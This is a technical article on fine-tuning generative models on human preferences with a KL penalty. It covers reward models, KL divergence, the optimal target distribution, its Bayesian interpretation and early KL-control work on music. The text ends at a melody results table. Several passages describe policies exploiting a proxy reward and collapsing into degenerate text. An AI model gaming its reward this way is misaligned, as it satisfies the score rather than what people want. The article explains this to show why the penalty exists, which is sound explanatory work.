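# Fine-tuning generative models on human preferences with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model

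## Pretrained models, human preferences and KL divergence

Fine-tuning on human preferences with a KL penalty changes what a generative model produces once it has already learned from data. A generative model outputs text, images, music or molecules by sampling from a probability distribution. Developers first fit that distribution to a large body of existing examples, in a stage called pretraining. They then train the model further to raise a score that represents human approval, from which they subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best-known use of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement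 Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty.

### Learning from data by maximum likelihood

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these:

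π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. The model generates text by drawing one token from its distribution, appending it, and repeating.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in the training corpus as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns a product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The text needs no labels, so the corpus can be very large. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more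 than 15 trillion tokens of text and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Pretraining produces a model of which text tends to occur, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For example, when Lambert prompted the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for gambling regulation and a note on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, partly with human-preference methods, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

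One could collect good answers and continue maximum-likelihood training on those alone. Developers do this, under the name supervised fine-tuning, and it helps a great deal. But the loss has defects that better examples do not remove. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, list three:

- The loss draws no distinction between an important error, such as an invented fact, and an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms.
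- It rewards the model for putting probability on every human example, including the bad ones.
- The model trains on text that people wrote but at generation time has to continue its own, so it can drift into situations that the training data did not contain.

They also measured how well likelihood predicts human preferences. Given two summaries from models already tuned on human feedback, people preferred the one with the higher log-probability under a supervised model at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on human comparisons agreed with people 62% of the time. Making the supervised model larger did not reliably improve its agreement with people.

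### From comparisons to a reward

Training on human preferences requires a score for each output, and people are bad at scoring outputs directly. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Even good labelers used the scale differently from each other, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing model. Asking labelers to pick the best output avoided much of this, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

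The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a a real-valued reward r(a) and sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each output's reward plus independent random noise and picks the output with the larger total. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the chance of picking a is exactly the sigmoid above.

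A reward model is a neural network that computes r. Developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. They fit it, again by maximum likelihood, to a dataset of human choices. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the network currently gives the two outputs in a pair rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first output is 0.73. If the labeler chose the first, the loss is 0.31, and a training step widens the gap slightly. If the labeler chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the step pushes the gap in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, training brings the predicted probabilities as close to the observed choices as the network allows.

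The predicted preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no prediction. Because the data don't determine the zero point, developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

The model also assumes that one number per output is enough to represent people's preferences. It treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared ranking, so a pair on which people split evenly because half want brevity and half want detail looks the same as a pair between which everyone is indifferent. Disagreement is not rare. When two of the researchers on the Ziegler paper each picked the best of four samples, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

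### Why the reward cannot stand alone

Once we have a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the language model to produce responses that score as high as possible. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The training algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

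The reward model is only a proxy for human preferences. It is trained on a limited set of comparisons between fairly ordinary pieces of text, and this training doesn't constrain its scores for strings unlike any of those. If such strings score well, an optimiser that maximises only the score will find them. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing human judgment with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Given a passage of fiction that broke off at "He had given her so much and she", the original model continued with "had no idea how to release that gift". The model trained for positive sentiment without a penalty produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and more of the same. Similar failures had occurred in earlier work on music and dialogue.

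The original model already contains a great deal of information about what fluent, relevant text looks like. To preserve this information, we keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model π_ref, and penalize the fine-tuned model for departing from it. The reference model is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the raw pretrained one. The penalty requires a measure of how far the fine-tuned model has departed from π_ref.

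### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all outcomes y

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outcomes drawn from P. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If a reference model π_ref answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and a policy π has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π, π_ref) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π_ref, π) = 0.51 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, because its value depends on the order of the distributions.

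| Reference model (yes / no) | Policy (yes / no) | KL(π, π_ref) | KL(π_ref, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives. KL(π, π_ref) is large there because it averages over the policy's own outputs, half of which are very improbable under the reference model. Preference fine-tuning normally uses this direction, which penalizes outputs like the gibberish above. KL(π_ref, π) averages over the reference model's outputs instead. It grows when the policy rarely produces something that the reference model does produce, and becomes infinite when the policy never produces it, as in the second row.

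KL(π, π_ref) penalises dropping an outcome much less. In the second row, the abandoned answer contributes nothing to the sum, but the surviving one brings the total to 0.69 nats. The claim in *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models (a common type of image generator), that a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" in this direction is therefore a little too strong. The divergence equals minus the entropy of the policy (its randomness) minus the average log-probability of its outputs under the reference model. Penalising it therefore favours some spread as well as plausible outputs, but the pressure is finite and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

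Papers differ in how they name the two directions. Lambert, like most of this literature, calls KL(π, π_ref) the reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call it the forward KL, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice matters in practice, though only for one small language model trained on mathematics. It tried both directions as the penalty and got better results with KL(π, π_ref). The paper tentatively suggests that the other direction kept the outputs more random than mathematical reasoning needs.

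Pretraining uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning penalty. Aboulalaâ shows that maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising KL(data, model). This heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything in its corpus, so a pretrained model covers good and bad text alike. The fine-tuning penalty discourages the policy from producing text to which the pretrained model gives little probability, but it doesn't force the policy to keep producing every kind of text the pretrained model covers.

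For text, the sum over all outcomes is far too long to compute, since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The product formula for sequence probabilities provides a way round this. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio for a whole response splits into one log-ratio per token:

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

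Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.05, and their sum is 0.64. A single token or response can come out negative, as the last token does here. The average over responses drawn from the policy cannot, and that average is the KL divergence of the sequence:

KL(π, π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

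A program can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from the policy, running both the policy and the pretrained model over the sampled tokens, and adding up the differences in log-probability. The comparison covers only the training prompts and the contexts that the policy reaches.

The KL divergence for a whole output is the sum of its per-token terms, so a figure in nats is hard to interpret without the output's length. Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment model to 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. Stiennon and colleagues let one policy reach about 250 nats on summaries of at most 48 tokens, or more than 5 nats per token. At that point, a typical token was over a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The policy's summaries repeatedly said that the poster "stubbornly postponees" something, although the gist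 of the original Reddit post was still roughly recognisable.

### The objective

The reward and the penalty now combine into one quantity. For prompts x from a training set and responses y drawn from the policy, fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

that is, the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who had scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles, so a policy that moved 10 nats had to gain a full standard deviation of reward to break even. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and a smaller one leaves it freer to pursue the reward.

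## The distribution that the objective aims at

For a given reward, reference model and β, exactly one policy maximises the objective, and a short formula describes it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, π*, gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call π* the target distribution. Fine-tuning would produce it if the training algorithm worked perfectly, so one can ask whether π* is desirable before asking whether training reaches it.

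### Deriving the formula

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Taking −β outside a single sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Let Z be their sum, which physicists and statisticians call the partition function. Dividing the terms by Z gives the distribution π*, so each term equals Z × π*(y), and the objective becomes

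J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second part is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the only maximiser, the best score is β log Z, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. *From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (2026), a paper on choosing frames from long videos, contains the same proof.

The penalty uses KL(π, π_ref), the policy's divergence from the model that training starts from. Maximising reward minus β times this divergence is equivalent to minimising KL(π, π*), the policy's divergence from the target distribution.

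*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the same distribution with calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the sum of the probabilities at one. At the optimum, the reward net of the penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

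### Three answers

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C to a question with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(3) = 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which sum to Z = 2.38. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution's probabilities, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

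| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Target, β = 3 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, a policy that always answers C gets a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of 2.996, so it scores about 0.004 on the objective. The reference model scores 0.40 and the target distribution 0.87. Always giving the highest-reward answer therefore scores worse than not fine-tuning.

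The target distribution depends only on differences in reward. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore doesn't affect the target.

Each target also has the highest expected reward of any policy at its KL divergence from the reference model or closer. No policy within 0.68 nats of this reference model can have an expected reward above 1.55, because it would then score higher than the target on the objective at β = 1, which the target maximizes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that varying β traces out the whole of this optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Setting a limit on the KL divergence and setting a KL coefficient are therefore two ways of choosing a point on the same curve.

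The target approaches the reference model as β goes to infinity, because every multiplier approaches 1. As β goes to zero, the probability moves onto the answers with the highest reward. In the example, that is C alone, and the KL divergence from the reference model reaches log(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative proportions from the reference model. For example, if the reward is instead a verifiable one, and B and C pass the check while A fails, the limit is 0.83 for B and 0.17 for C. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on training models with automatic verifiers, describes this filtered distribution as the closest to the reference model, in KL, among all those that put probability only on correct answers.

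A tiny β still differs from no penalty. At β = 0 the objective no longer distinguishes between ways of dividing probability among correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that always gives one correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of correct answers. Minimising KL(π, filtered model) instead does not work either. The filtered model gives wrong answers probability zero, while a neural language model gives every string positive probability, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the network can represent.

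An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite, which no finite reward can offset. Neural language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a large enough reward can usually make an unlikely answer likely. An answer with reference probability 10⁻¹² needs a reward advantage of about 27.6 × β to become as probable as an answer whose reference probability is close to one. That is a very large gap at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is 2.8.

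### The partition function

*BASIS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, expresses Z(x) as the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, and the reference model succeeds with probability p, then Z(x) equals 1 − p + p × exp(1/β). Z(x) is therefore larger for easier prompts, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses it to gauge difficulty when scheduling training problems.

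For text, computing Z exactly is infeasible, as it is for the KL divergence, and every prompt has its own Z. Z can be estimated by averaging over samples, but the estimate is unreliable because rare responses with high rewards can dominate the average. In the example at β = 0.5, answer C contributes 89% of Z, although the reference model gives it only 5% of the time. A real prompt may have a response that contributes as large a share of Z but appears only once in a billion samples.

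Reinforcement learning does not require computing Z, because β log Z is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels.

Language models also have to generate π* one token at a time. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out what this requires. Write V(prefix) for the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might complete a partial response. Then

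π*(next token | prefix) = π_ref(next token | prefix) × V(prefix + next token) / V(prefix)

The right probability for the first word of an answer thus depends on the rewards of all the answers that could begin with that word. During fine-tuning, the network has to learn this dependence from scores on finished answers.

### The formula as Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the whole method.

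Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues therefore blame the objective, which treats a language model as a way to choose the best action and gives no weight to the distribution the model learned in pretraining. On their account, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into updating a prior.

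Their derivation sets β = 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O with P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). For example, r(y) might be the log-probability that the text y is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / P(O = 1)

This is the target distribution, and Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive. The two assumptions are mild, because one can subtract a constant from any reward that has an upper limit and absorb β by rescaling. Fine-tuning then becomes an instance of variational inference, the standard technique of searching a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior.

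One way to condition on O is to draw answers from the reference model and keep each one with probability exp((r − 3)/β), where 3 is the highest reward of the three answers. At β = 1, this keeps C every time, B 14% of the time and A 5% of the time. Of 1,000 draws, it keeps about 50 Cs, 34 Bs and 35 As, so C makes up 50 of the 119 kept answers, or 0.42, which is its target probability. This procedure, called rejection sampling, is exact but can be very slow. Zhao and colleagues wanted stories from a small story-writing model that a classifier judged more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

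### Whether a reward is evidence

In some applications, the Bayesian interpretation is exact. In the video paper *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, the reward is the log-probability that a multimodal language model assigns to an answer, given the selected frames. At β = 1, the target is the ordinary Bayesian posterior over selections of frames. Other values of β give a tempered posterior, which weights the evidence more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does.

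A score from a human-preference reward model is different, because no event has occurred whose probability is exp(r/β), and there is no hidden fact about which response is "true". One can invent such an event, such as the survival of a draw in the procedure above, but its probability is then defined by the reward and β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly uses weaker terms, describing π* as a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) as a pseudo-likelihood. Statisticians obtain a Gibbs posterior by updating a prior with a chosen loss function instead of a likelihood.

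The difference matters most for β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines how far the evidence moves the prior. A Gibbs posterior needs a separate number for this, called the learning rate, which corresponds to 1/β. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) stresses that the choice is crucial because the loss and the prior can be on entirely different scales. Statisticians can at least check their choice. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) tunes the learning rate until regions meant to contain the true value with a stated probability do contain it that often. In one example in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a calibration method of this kind achieved the desired 95% coverage, while another method, SafeBayes, tended to choose too large a learning rate and fell short, sometimes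 badly.

Preference fine-tuning has no equivalent check, because there is no true response for π* to cover, so developers set β by other means. According to *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β to reach it. In Bayesian terms, this method first fixes how far to move from the prior, then sets the strength of the evidence to produce that shift.

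The Bradley-Terry model supplies a natural unit for the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer response a to response b. The odds are 1.5, so exp(r(a) − r(b)) = 1.5. At β = 1, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by 1.5. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, as ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would. A small β therefore turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty. A developer may want this, but it is hard to defend as an inference from the evidence.

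### What the Bayesian reading adds

The two readings describe the same objective, so both imply the same optimum. Any advantage of the Bayesian reading must come from what it leads people to notice or try.

The most useful part of Korbak and colleagues' account is probably that it separates choosing a target distribution, which they call modelling, from approximating it, which they call inference. A fine-tuned model can disappoint because the target fails to capture what people want or because training has not reached the target, and these problems have different remedies. The separation also allows for other ways to approximate the target. For example, one can filter samples from the reference model, which requires no training, to check whether the target is good before fine-tuning a model towards it.

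Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They compare it with generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence from a target in the opposite direction, KL(target, π). This is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, since the average is over samples from the target instead of the policy, yet they say it gets comparable results. They argue that the divergence must be responsible for the success, because maximising reward without minimising a divergence fails, while minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning. This shows that a sensible target matters, but not that reward is unimportant, because the targets in both methods already contain the developers' preferences.

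The formula also implies that the order of updates doesn't affect the target. If a developer fine-tunes on one reward, then uses the result as the reference model for a second, the final target is π_ref × exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂), up to normalisation, whichever reward came first. So if two runs that differ only in the order of the stages produce different models, at least one has not reached the target distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis (Korbak, 2024), treats alignment as a series of such updates, in which the posterior from one can serve as the prior for the next.

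Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also could not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) had found at Anthropic. The formula for the target distribution partly explains this. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the target's expected reward exceeds the reference model's by s²/β, and its KL divergence from the reference model is s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s × √(2 KL), an exact square-root law. But this describes how the target changes as β falls, whereas Bai and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence during training runs.

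### Should the target be spread out at all?

Korbak and colleagues hold that even if the reward were perfect and one text really were the best, we would not want the model to produce only that text. Critics find this unpersuasive because someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze is better served by a shortest path than by a range of nearly shortest ones. They add that when people do want variety, the reward can favor it directly, for example by scoring each attempt on the assumption that the previous ones failed. Staying close to web text seems to them an odd way to get ten usefully different answers. On this view, the penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

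A full distribution is useful even when only one answer is needed. It carries information about the model's uncertainty, and some methods improve accuracy by sampling several lines of reasoning and comparing the answers. The more important reason to aim for a distribution is that nobody has a perfect reward function. Korbak's thesis argues that human text carries a lot of information about human preferences that a reward function is likely to miss. If so, the reward model only has to work on text fairly close to what people write, not on arbitrary strings.

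This reply is reasonable, but it means that the target should be spread out because the reward is untrustworthy, rather than because variety is good in itself. In that case, β should be larger wherever the reward model is less reliable, but the standard objective uses the same β for every response.

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what the model is for. If it is a predictor of text, fine-tuning can be a way to condition its predictions, and a posterior is the natural goal. If it is an agent that searches the web or carries out tasks, one usually wants the best action in each situation. One can still define a target distribution for each situation, but there is less reason to keep it spread out.

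### How close training gets

Korbak's thesis distinguishes the claim that RLHF conditions the reference model "in the limit" from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave like conditioned versions of it. The mathematics supports only the first claim, because it describes the exact optimum.

The trained policy can differ from π* for several reasons. The network may be unable to represent π* at any setting of its weights, in which case the optimum is the representable policy with the smallest KL(π, π*). Training also stops after a limited number of samples, so it may never sample a rare response to which the target gives high probability. And as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes, practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) optimise approximations to the objective. Some runs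 omit the explicit penalty. The RLHF Book's lecture shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. With β = 0 the formula does not define a target, so the final policy depends on the algorithm and on when training stops. Defenders of the Bayesian reading answer that small update steps and early stopping act as implicit KL penalties, which is plausible, but these implicit penalties need not lead to π*.

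The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*) gives a partial measure of the gap between a policy π and the target π*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it to justify judging algorithms by reward minus KL penalty. If one policy scores 0.2 higher than another at β = 0.1, it is 2 nats closer to the target. Without Z, however, one cannot tell whether the two distances are 1 and 3 nats or 41 and 43.

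Zhao and colleagues measured how far trained models end up from the target, using tasks small enough to bound log Z closely from above and below. Each target was a reference model conditioned on an event with a known probability, so the Bayesian reading holds exactly. PPO finished 0.98 nats from the target when a 33-million-parameter model had to write stories that a classifier would call toxic, and 1.04 nats away when GPT-2 Medium had to write one-star reviews. In the third task, a single network had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into any given 10-token continuation. PPO finished an average of 19.4 nats from the target, or about 1.3 nats per generated token. A method trained on exact samples from the target did better, but was still 13.3 nats away. The upper bound on log Z requires an exact sample from the target, which is easy to obtain in such tasks but seldom available for a chat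 model with a learned reward.

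## KL-control from a pretrained prior: music, molecules and dialogue

The KL-regularised objective came to generative models from control theory, which studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest cost. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a system that moves at random from state to state with known probabilities. A controller can change these probabilities in any way it likes. At each step it pays the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, plus a cost that depends on the state. Most control problems require a search over actions in every state, but here a formula gives the best probabilities:

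new probability of moving to state j = old probability × z(j) / normaliser

In this formula, z(j) = exp(−v(j)), where v(j) is the lowest expected total cost from state j onwards. The values of z satisfy a set of linear equations, so even large problems can be solved fairly quickly.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best policy biases the coin so that heads has probability 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin fair has an average cost of 0.50, and forcing it to land tails every time has a cost of 0.69, all of it KL divergence from the fair coin.

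Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the penalty to whole trajectories and named the resulting class of problems KL control. The best distribution over trajectories is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exp(−total cost) and normalised, which is the target distribution at β = 1 with the negative total cost as the reward. In one task, the controller must move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four positions, one block at a time. The solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, because both routes are equally good.

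These results assume that the controller can produce any transition probabilities. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that this is not true in general. A motor command can shift where a robot is likely to end up, but it can't remove the noise from the robot's movements. Text generation does satisfy the assumption. The state is the text so far, and choosing a token fixes the next state, so a policy is a set of transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that this kind of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and to variational inference when they are random.

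### A prior that stays fixed

Some early KL-control methods used the penalty only as a temporary aid to learning. Rawlik and colleagues introduced Ψ-learning, which uses the policy from each round as the prior for the next. In the example with answers A, B and C, two rounds at β = 1 produce the target distribution for β = 0.5, and further rounds approach the policy that always answers C. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced G-learning, which penalises divergence from a simple prior, uniform in the experiments, and reduces the weight of the penalty as the agent gathers data. Both methods ultimately aim for the policy with the lowest cost, however far it is from the starting point.

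*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first posted in 2016) instead used a generative model trained on data as the prior and kept it fixed throughout. Earlier work had used pretraining as a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which could then overwrite what the model had learned. That is reasonable if the reward captures everything one wants. *Sequence Tutor* was designed for cases where it does not, so that the data supplies most of the behaviour and the reward corrects particular faults.

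Their starting point is an LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network that was widely used for sequences before transformers. The algorithm makes three copies of it. One copy, the "Reward RNN", is the reference model, and its weights never change. Reinforcement learning trains another copy. The remaining copy follows the trained one slowly and supplies stable learning targets. For each token, the reward is

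r/β + log π_ref(token | prefix) − log π(token | prefix)

where r is the task reward. (Jaques and colleagues write c for β and p for π_ref.) Suppose β is 0.5 and a note earns a task reward of 1. If the reference model gives the note probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.4, the total reward is 2 − 1.39 = 0.61. The expected sum of these rewards over a sequence is the standard objective divided by β, so it has the same optimum.

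### Three ways to learn the value of a token

Sequence Tutor uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each possible next token, meaning its immediate reward plus the total reward that can follow it. Training moves each estimate towards a target computed from the estimates one step later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the contribution of later steps. PPO, the usual algorithm in later work on language models, instead adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

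Jaques and colleagues compared three versions. Writing s for the prefix, a for the next token, and s′ and a′ for the prefix and token one step later, the learning targets are

Q(s, a) = r/β + log π_ref(a | s) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Ψ(s, a) = r/β + log π_ref(a | s) + γ × log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

G(s, a) = r/β + γ × log Σ π_ref(a′ | s′) exp(G(s′, a′))

with the maximum and the sums running over the possible tokens a′.

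The Q-learning version adds log π_ref to the reward but leaves out −log π. The objective therefore doesn't reward randomness, and the optimal policy always picks the highest-value token. Such a policy is a poor generator, so after training Jaques and colleagues sampled each token with probability proportional to exp(Q).

Ψ-learning includes −log π, which turns the maximum into the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its policy gives each token probability proportional to exp(Ψ). For answers A, B and C at β = 1, the values of r + log π_ref are −0.36, −0.39 and 0.004. Their maximum, 0.004, is the score of always answering C, while the log of their summed exponentials, 0.87, is the score of the target distribution. At the last step of a sequence, sampling in proportion to exp(Q) still gives exactly the target distribution. The Q-learning version goes wrong at earlier steps because it undervalues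 prefixes with many good continuations.

G-learning has the same objective as Ψ-learning but splits Ψ into log π_ref + G. The network learns only the correction G, and the policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(G). With perfect learning, the two methods would produce the same policy, so any difference between them in an experiment comes from errors in training.

### Melodies

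Jaques and colleagues trained the LSTM on melodies from 30,000 songs. Its worst fault was repetition, and 63.3% of the notes it generated were part of an excessively repeated run. They then wrote a reward function based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating motifs, and included a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note. They set β to 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

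| Measure | Pretrained | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Starts on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
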